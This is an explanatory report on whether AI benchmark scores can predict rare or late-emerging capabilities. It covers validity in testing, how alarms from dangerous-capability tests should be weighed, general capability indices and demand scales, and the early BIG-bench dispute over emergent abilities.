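# Can AI capability benchmarks predict rare and late-emerging capabilities?

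## What it takes for a benchmark to predict a capability

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. AI companies and governments now also use the scores to help judge whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, and whether the next model will be able to. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

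A laboratory often has scores for its current model while it is training the next one, and it cannot always wait until training ends to decide whether the new model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic's original policy was similar. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic released a substantially different version of the policy in February 2026.

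A recent case shows how little notice a laboratory may have. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model, based largely on evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) then reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework as its models approached thresholds that mostly date from 2023. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical. Both judgements about Astra relied on tests of the model itself. A forecast from earlier models' scores would have given OpenAI more time, if a reliable one were possible.

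A capability is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the philosophers' definition, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines it. For example, a model may be able to write a program that exploits a software flaw but hardly ever write one unasked.

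Every benchmark score depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's capability through prompting, tools, a computing budget and sometimes extra training on the task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. It cites Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which observed that models that fail without tools or worked examples often succeed with a better set-up. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that one attempt at elicitation did not work. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI says it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds it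 difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task.

### One test, five kinds of validity

For a century, psychologists have studied the related problem of what one can conclude about people from their test scores. They call this validity and distinguish several kinds, which GPQA can illustrate. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, described as "Google-proof" because a web search should not be enough to answer them. Suppose a laboratory wants to treat a rising GPQA score as a warning that its models could help someone with dangerous chemistry.

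Content validity is the extent to which a test's questions cover the relevant material. Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA in detail, using evidence from its original paper, and rate its content validity favourably as a test of answering science questions. Experts wrote the questions, and the gap between expert and non-expert performance suggests that they require specialised knowledge, though they may leave out some subfields. GPQA's coverage is much less complete as a test of dangerous chemistry, since no multiple-choice question requires a model to work out why a real reaction failed.

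Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. If GPQA measures scientific reasoning, then memory for facts and skill at multiple choice should not account for the score. Salaudeen and colleagues doubt that GPQA meets this standard, because the original GPQA paper does not report how GPQA accuracy correlates with other explicit tests of reasoning.

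Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outside result, called the criterion. For the laboratory, a suitable criterion might be how much a model helps chemists with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure. The laboratory would need both results for a range of models, to check whether the models with higher GPQA scores also helped more. When the criterion is measured after the test, this agreement is called predictive validity. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of predictive validity for GPQA, because nobody had compared its scores with later performance on specialised assessments.

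Psychologists use a person's school test to predict that same person's later degree. An AI laboratory, however, wants to use one model's scores to predict the abilities of another model that does not exist yet. It has to forecast how the next model will score and then infer the capability from that score, and either step can go wrong even if the other is sound.

Incremental validity is how much a test adds to a prediction based on a general capability score (one number per model, combining many benchmarks). Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, takes the idea from the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who set it out in 1963. It matters for AI because strong models tend to be strong at everything. On the leaderboard Zhu studied, which includes GPQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of twelve benchmarks was 0.79. With correlations that high, GPQA could track a model's ability to help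 with chemistry very well and still add nothing to what a laboratory would learn from a coding test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, apply the same standard to tests of common sense.

Whether GPQA is valid therefore depends on the claim its scores are used to support. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can support a narrow claim about exam questions without supporting a broad one about reasoning.

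Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a procedure for checking what a benchmark score supports. A measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so whoever draws the conclusion should list those assumptions and look for evidence on each. A score predicts performance on fresh questions of the same kind only if the benchmark's questions played no part in building the model, are a fair sample, and are numerous enough. Predicting performance on other benchmarks also requires that performance hold up when the tasks, data and scoring change. Concluding that a model has the ability itself requires an argument that the tasks capture what is essential in that ability. Basing a decision on the score further requires a rule that reflects what is at stake. An inference fails if any step it depends on fails.

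Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition for years. When researchers rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how good any model is. A reliable ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two methods, but it may not be enough for a laboratory with a danger threshold, because a model can rank first without crossing the threshold.

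*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed the literature, which helps show how often benchmark makers check such things. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about the benchmark's purpose, the source of its tasks, its scoring method and its makers' claims.

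Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but this included cases where the makers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just under a third (31.2%) included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which was the closest item counted to a check against a criterion.

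Bean and colleagues also show how a sampling choice can make a benchmark a poor predictor. Some benchmarks reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. These questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which probably include many of the tests for dangerous capabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed roughly 210 safety benchmarks, which are closer to those tests, and found similar problems. Of these benchmarks, 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework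 or standard, and 68% relied on isolated single exchanges with the model. It is also hard to validate a new benchmark by comparing it with an old one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that few if any existing benchmarks have passed a test of construct validity, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one that is itself invalid.

### Three problems that "rare" can hide

People who worry that benchmarks will miss rare capabilities may mean any of three things, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another.

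A late-emerging capability is absent from weaker models and present in stronger ones. It is rare across models, but a strong model that has it may show it every time. Testing whether a benchmark can predict such a capability requires several generations of models and a forecast recorded before the stronger ones existed. Without such a forecast, researchers can run a backtest, in which they hide the later models' results, forecast them from the earlier models, and compare the two. A backtest is weaker evidence because the person who designs the method usually knows the results already.

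A rare behaviour is an output that a given model produces in a very small share of attempts. Measuring it requires a very large number of attempts with the same model, or a sound way of estimating how often it occurs from fewer attempts. Testing more models does not help. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, while a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about a hundred harmful answers daily.

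A benchmark can also miss a capability because nobody has written a test for it, even if the capability is neither rare nor late-emerging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement of research priorities, observes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system's release. No score, however precise, is evidence about a task that the test leaves out. Useful evidence comes from open-ended searches by experts and from records of what the system does in use. This evidence should be dated, because once a capability has been seen, anyone can find a test that would have caught it.

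The categories overlap when a late-emerging capability first appears as a rare behaviour. A model may solve a task once in several thousand tries, for example, and its successor may solve it half the time. Bean and colleagues mention that when Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials of dangerous-capability tasks, the best scores came from outputs the model was unlikely to produce. An evaluator who allows ten tries per task will record the same zero for a model that can never do the task and for one that seldom does it.

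### Why zeros defeat a correlation

Those zeros create a difficulty for anyone who wants to establish criterion validity for a late-emerging capability. The usual measure is a correlation between test scores *x* and criterion results *y* across a set of models:

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x · s_y)

Here cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities rise together, and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. If every model so far scores zero on the criterion, then s_y and the covariance are both zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the correlation is undefined for any test, good or bad. Psychologists call a milder form of this problem restricted range, in which all scores are so similar that a real relationship becomes hard to detect. Salaudeen and colleagues list it among the threats to criterion validity.

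The first capable model helps less than one might hope in identifying which benchmarks predict a capability. Suppose ten models fail the criterion and an eleventh, the newest, succeeds. Any test on which the eleventh model scores highest, with no ties, then has a rank correlation of exactly 0.5 with the criterion. This is true whether the test covers chemistry or French verbs, and the release date has the same correlation. With only one success, we cannot distinguish a test of the relevant skill from anything else that increases over time, as many measures do. In Zhu's data, the release date accounts for about half the variance in the main factor behind the benchmark scores.

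When models all score zero on a task, evaluators can measure something that improves sooner, such as partial credit, an easier version of the task, or a component skill (a precursor evaluation). This gives them scores to correlate with benchmark results, but they must assume that the substitute improves along with the real capability, and nobody can check that until the real capability appears.

Even when the criterion varies, the sample is small. Gevers and Daelemans had 23 models from six families, so they call their family-level results descriptive. Zhu started with 548 rows, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Each row is one model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times.

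Models with different names are not always separate cases. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the models' parameters to confirm that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimates how closely models are related and uses only those estimates to predict about 48% of the variance in their benchmark performance.

With 23 independent models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.81, which is wide but clearly above zero. If the 23 models instead fall into six families, and models within a family are moderately similar (an intraclass correlation of 0.5), the standard correction makes them equivalent to about ten independent models. The interval then runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.89, so the same data no longer rule out the possibility that the test predicts nothing.

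### What an alarm is worth

Suppose someone solves all this and builds a good warning test. Using invented figures, say that 1% of models are dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%.

A test can be useful even if 85% of its alarms are false, because an alarm may still raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to 15%. How much weight an alarm deserves depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in five were dangerous, about 82% of the same test's alarms would be correct. The share of dangerous models may well rise from one generation to the next, so the share of false alarms among earlier models is a poor guide to whether the next alarm is correct.

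Whether to act on the alarms also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm leads to a delay and safeguards that the model did not need. Count that as one unit of harm, and suppose that a dangerous model that gets through does *L* units more harm than one the laboratory catches in time. Of the 585 alarms, 495 are false and 90 are true, so acting on all of them does 495 units of harm and prevents 90*L*. This is worthwhile if *L* is greater than 5.5. A company that thinks an undetected attack tool would do six times the harm of an unnecessary delay should act on every alarm, even though most of them are false.

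The same calculation applies to the 9,415 models that pass, ten of which are dangerous. Putting safeguards on all of them anyway loses 9,405 units and saves 10*L*, so it is worthwhile once *L* is above about 940. For harms that large, which might include a weapon capable of mass casualties, passing this test is no reason to relax safeguards. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss such trade-offs as inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence, and hold that the consequences of using a score must inform how much evidence one demands. Salaudeen and colleagues would require stronger evidence the more serious the possible harm, and independent replication when the harm is grave.

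The 90% figure deserves the most suspicion. Estimating a test's catch rate requires running the test on models already known to be dangerous, and no such models exist for a capability that no model has yet shown. If a developer has five such models and the test flags all five, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 55% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), even if the five count as independent cases.

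## General capability scores and what they leave out

There may be few known dangerous models, but every developer has scores from dozens of ordinary benchmarks. Several research groups have combined such scores into measures that predict how a model will do on other tasks. If benchmarks can forecast capabilities at all, these measures should, because the researchers designed and tested them for that purpose.

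### One number from many benchmarks

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, much as AI models do, and proposed that a single general ability lay behind the pattern. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, splits each score into a part that comes from the shared ability and a part peculiar to the test:

x_ij = λ_j · g_i + e_ij

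Here x_ij is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The model's general ability is g_i, the loading λ_j measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e_ij is the rest of the score. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9, general ability accounts for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variance in its scores. The other 19% comes from narrower skills, luck and mistakes in the answer key.

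Analysts can add more factors, such as one for knowledge and another for reasoning. Zhu cites earlier analyses of language models that found three or eight factors, and concludes that the number depends as much on the analyst's rule for keeping factors as on the data. Software estimates both abilities and loadings from the correlations between benchmarks, so a benchmark gets a high loading only if its scores rise and fall with those of the others.

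Factor analysis describes models that already exist. Observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, extend the idea to models that nobody has trained yet. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from a model's size or training compute. As Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains, Ruan and colleagues replaced size with a few summary numbers drawn from the model's benchmark scores. The method has two equations:

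S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

E_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

S_m is the set of summary numbers for model *m*, and C_m is the computation used to train it. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families because some developers get more out of the same computation. E_m is accuracy on the task of interest, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. To forecast a larger model's accuracy in a known family, a forecaster puts its planned computation into the first equation and the result into the second.

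The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, solves a different problem. Developers stop running old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and old models never took the new ones, so a plain average would compare models on different tests. The index uses a method that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, which, according to Zhu, stitches 38 benchmarks and 179 models onto a single scale. It gives each model a capability C_m and each benchmark a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

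score of model *m* on benchmark *b* ≈ σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that point should score about 73%, and a model one unit below it about 27%. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark allow a rough comparison between models tested on only one of them. The absolute numbers are arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores.

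With such an index, a forecaster can extend the trend in C_m into next year and convert the result into an expected score on any benchmark of known difficulty. This makes the index useful for following overall progress, but how well it predicts a particular dangerous skill depends on how closely that skill follows the general trend.

### Rating the tasks

A general score also does little to predict how a model will do on individual questions. If a model solves 80% of a set of competition problems, the score does not show which 20% it fails. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by measuring what each question demands, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published a revised version under the same title in *Nature* (2026).

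They began by writing 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to "5+". Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover unusualness and length, which can make a task harder without requiring more skill. Each level has a description and three example tasks. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may rate a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

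OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions and turned the results into ability profiles. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand. At each level they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a model weak in chemistry would not appear weak in logic. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions.

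These profiles can explain results that look contradictory. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It solves 90.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose typical demands on those scales are 2, 1 and 0, but only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, yet anyone who had seen only the GSM8K score would have badly overestimated the OlymMATH Hard score.

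Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 19 ratings of each question and the model's record of successes and failures. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. If one question is picked at random from those the model answered correctly and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

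They tested the predictor on unseen questions from familiar benchmarks, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. For comparison, they trained two other predictors on the text of the questions, one a language model fine-tuned for the purpose and the other a random forest using a numerical summary of the words. The averages give more weight to the stronger models:

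| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summary | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings are no better than the fine-tuned language model at separating successes from failures on familiar benchmarks, but they are better on new ones. Their predicted success rates are also more accurate there, differing from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

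*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of research it helped produce, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83.

The results were worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar benchmarks to 0.71 on new ones. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the range of demands that the training questions cover and a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, better data would help. Even so, a laboratory worried about new capabilities most needs predictions for its strongest model, and o1 had one of the largest drops in predictability.

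The method also needs results from the model whose performance it predicts, so it can forecast how an existing model will do on a new task, but not how a model that doesn't exist yet will do. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that observational scaling laws can forecast new models from a known family, but only on benchmarks already processed. To foresee a late-emerging capability, a forecaster would have to predict how a new model will perform on a task that no earlier model could do.

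### What a narrow benchmark adds

A laboratory could drop its specialised tests if one general capability score predicted everything it needed to know. Several recent studies measure how much information it would lose by relying on such a score alone.

Kearns argues that both standard methods are flawed. Factor analysis leaves out model size, so the "general ability" it finds in language models is largely a stand-in for size. Observational scaling laws ignore measurement error, so their summary numbers fit the benchmarks at hand too closely to carry over well to new ones. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some allowance for error. On a large set of public leaderboard results, its capability estimates predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

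Zhu reports that in a plain factor analysis of Kearns's data, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tests shared, and that this factor correlated with the number of parameters in each model. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains.

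Developers of frontier models rarely publish the sizes of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or work by AI agents, measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, then tested them on the 96 model configurations with complete scores.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. After adjusting every score for release date, Zhu compared the strength of each factor with what random numbers would produce. Only one factor was stronger than chance, so the hypothesis of a separate economic factor failed. Zhu had also predicted that the date adjustment would cut the main factor's share of the common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The actual drop was 14.9, a very narrow miss,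 but the uncertainty was so large (−5.3 to 32.7 points) that the exact figure means little.

The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 3.7% of the total variance (95% interval, 1.9% to 5.5%). The gain is small but probably real, at least for the linear methods that predicted best. With methods built on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the factors.

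The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. A structural test keeps a factor only if enough benchmarks share it strongly enough to stand out from noise, which is a hard standard to meet with 96 configurations. A predictive test counts any pattern that improves the forecasts, even slightly. The predictive test is more relevant for rare capabilities, because a skill that only a few models have will add too little shared variance to form a factor. A structural analysis could therefore show a single general ability even when a few models have a new skill.

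Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the data contain more structure than a single average captures. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so each prediction could draw on the other three. The models also took turns as test cases, so most predictions used data from models newer than the one being predicted, which a real forecaster would not have.

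Gevers and Daelemans asked what commonsense benchmarks add to predictions based on a model's size and its scores on unrelated tests. They ran 23 models on four popular commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and three control tests of grammar, science and mathematics. They then checked how well these scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that depend on unstated background knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character falsely believes.

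After they adjusted for model size, model family and the control scores, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With so few models, this is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing. In a second analysis, closer to practical use, they trained a predictor on five model families and applied it to the sixth, with and without the commonsense scores.

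On the false-belief task, size and control scores alone gave an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. On a task about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense scores helped a little on one more task, and on three others the result depended on which measure of performance Gevers and Daelemans used. On the remaining two tasks, including sarcasm, every version of the predictor did worse than guessing the average.

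A narrow benchmark can therefore add a great deal, but its name doesn't reliably show which tasks it will help predict. Across the study, benchmarks and tasks from the same domain correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs did. Cleaning up a benchmark did not reliably help either. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of the same test. The study used open models of modest size and everyday tasks, so the numbers will not transfer directly to hacking or biology. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a benchmark will help predict a dangerous skill just because it has "cyber" or "bio" in its name.

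### How often a good score will be surprised

Zhu's figures of 77% and 81% are high enough for choosing between models. But a laboratory looking for dangerous exceptions has to consider what could fall within the remaining 20% or so.

Suppose a general score explains 80% of the variance in some target capability. The typical size of a forecast error, measured in standard deviations of the capability across models, is then

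√(1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.45

A model forecast to perform at the average would beat about 84% of other models if it turned out one standard deviation better than forecast. The typical forecast error is 0.45 standard deviations, so an error this large is about 2.2 times the typical one (1 / 0.45). If the errors follow a normal distribution, a model will exceed its forecast by at least that much about 1.3% of the time.

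For one capability, a laboratory might accept those odds. But the laboratory does not know in advance which capability will surprise it, and it may be watching many. With 20 capabilities whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one such surprise is

1 − (1 − 0.0127)^20 ≈ 0.22

Although the general score predicts each item on the list well, roughly two in nine new models would beat their forecast on at least one item by one standard deviation or more.

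The same calculation shows how much the small gain in Zhu's predictive test matters. The chance of at least one surprise among 20 capabilities would be about 30% with errors as large as those of the simple average, and about 19% with those of the three-factor version. An improvement of four percentage points in explained variance would prevent about a third of the surprises, because surprises come from the tail of the error distribution, and a slightly narrower spread makes errors that large much rarer.

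Both assumptions in the calculation are doubtful. Errors are probably not independent, because a new training method may improve several related skills together. This would make surprises less frequent, but more of them would arrive at once. The errors may not be normally distributed either. If they follow a common heavy-tailed curve with the same spread (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the chance of a surprise of one standard deviation rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%, but the chance of a surprise of two standard deviations rises from about 4 in a million to about 1 in 450. The estimated chance of the largest surprises therefore depends almost entirely on which curve is right, and 96 configurations are too few to settle that.

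The 80% figure also overstates how well the score can forecast future models. It measures how well the score predicts the performance of models like those already tested, but a forecaster also has to guess the next model's general score.

### Tasks that no model solves

The obvious way to build a score that predicts well is to gather many questions, keep the ones that correlate with the results one wants to predict, and drop the rest. This makes sense for most purposes, but it tends to discard the questions that matter most for predicting late-emerging capabilities.

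The procedure drops any question that every model fails, since a row of zeros correlates with nothing. A question that exactly one model solves does have a correlation with general ability, but usually a small one. If *n* models took the test and the one that succeeded is *z* standard deviations above average in general ability, the correlation is

r = z / √(n − 1)

If only the best of 100 models solves a question, and that model is 2.5 standard deviations above average in general ability, the correlation between solving the question and general ability is 0.25. For a question that only the better half of the models solve, the correlation is about 0.80. Keeping only questions with correlations above 0.3 would therefore remove the first question and keep the second. If the only model that solves a question has average general ability, the correlation is zero, so that question would be removed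 too, even though it reveals the kind of exception that a general score fails to predict.

Keeping the question would not help much if the score is an average, because one new success on a test of 1,000 questions raises a model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

The Epoch index does not select individual questions, but it has the same problem with whole benchmarks. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the formula fits better and better as the benchmark's difficulty, D_b, increases without limit. The scores show only that the benchmark is too hard for the models tested, and the next model might fall short by one unit or by fifty. A first nonzero score still leaves the difficulty uncertain. If the best model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above that model's capability with a slope of 1, but 19.5 units above it with a slope of 0.2.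 The zeros of weaker models narrow the range somewhat, but a forecaster still needs a few more scores before the index can give a useful date.

Rules about missing data can have a similar effect. Zhu kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, which excluded APEX-Agents, a recent test of AI agents. The rule was reasonable because factor analysis needs complete data. But new and expensive tests will often have few scores, and a new capability may first appear on them.

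Test designers have good reasons to discard odd questions. A question that every model fails may have a wrong answer key, and a single success may be a lucky guess or a memorised answer. Removing such questions usually makes a test a better measure of general ability. A laboratory that wants early warning of new capabilities could set these questions aside and have an expert examine each first success, with little effect on the general score.

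Demand scales are another option, because they can rate tasks that no existing model can solve. GPT-4o rates each question by comparing it with written descriptions, so even an unsolved task can receive a rating of, say, 4 for logical reasoning and 5 for chemistry. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the ratings do not depend on which models or benchmarks are in the study. In principle, a forecaster could rate a dangerous task today, track the relevant abilities across successive models, and warn others when those abilities approach the required levels.

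The current scales rate everything at level 5 or above as "5+", so a task just beyond today's models and one far beyond them can have identical ratings, and would then get identical forecasts. A random forest makes this worse because it predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar questions in its training data and can't extend a trend beyond that data.

The ability curves continue beyond level 5, but largely by assumption. When Zhou and colleagues fitted each curve, they added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half of the total weight. This is a sensible way to make the curve fall eventually, but it means the predicted success rate at level 7 depends heavily on the artificial point.

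The new benchmarks in the test were also all ones that the models could at least partly solve. GPT-4o scored 27% on its worst benchmark in the collection, a set of chemistry tasks, and o1 solved 84% of all the questions. The AUROC of 0.75 therefore shows that demand ratings can separate easier from harder questions on an unfamiliar benchmark when a model can answer some of them, but it is not evidence about tasks that every model fails.

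A language model may also be a poor judge of tasks it cannot do. GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, and a rater who does not know how to solve a problem may miss what makes it hard. The comparison with human raters is reassuring for ordinary questions, but the human raters might have had the same difficulty with the hardest ones.

Zhou and colleagues recognise the shortage of hard questions and plan to extend the scales. They would re-rate questions now rated 5+ using a second set of descriptions that runs from 5 to 10+, and add harder questions, including some adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Researchers could then run a proper backtest by taking tasks that all 15 models failed, rating them without looking at any later results, predicting the order in which newer models would solve them, and comparing that order with what happened.

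## BIG-bench and the dispute over sudden capabilities

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, contributed by researchers from many institutions. Its organisers wanted to extrapolate future capabilities as well as measure present ones. Every small model failed many of the tasks that some larger model later passed. These results started a dispute in 2022, which continues today, about whether capabilities can arrive without warning.

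### A smooth loss and sudden scores

A language model learns by predicting text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigns probability *p* to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The average loss over a large body of text falls along a power law as developers add computation, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Researchers have traced such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude.

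Scores on individual tasks were much less orderly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with up to about 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%.

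The two patterns are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where daily temperatures vary far more than seasonal averages. They warn that harmful capabilities might appear just as abruptly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave late-emerging capabilities their usual name, "emergent abilities". On a graph, the score for such an ability stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Wei and colleagues also claimed that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and much of the later dispute is about this claim.

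"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The model sees two worked examples and must then write the exact answer. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero through several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations). The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed a similar curve but did not rise until 68 billion parameters and roughly five times as much computation.

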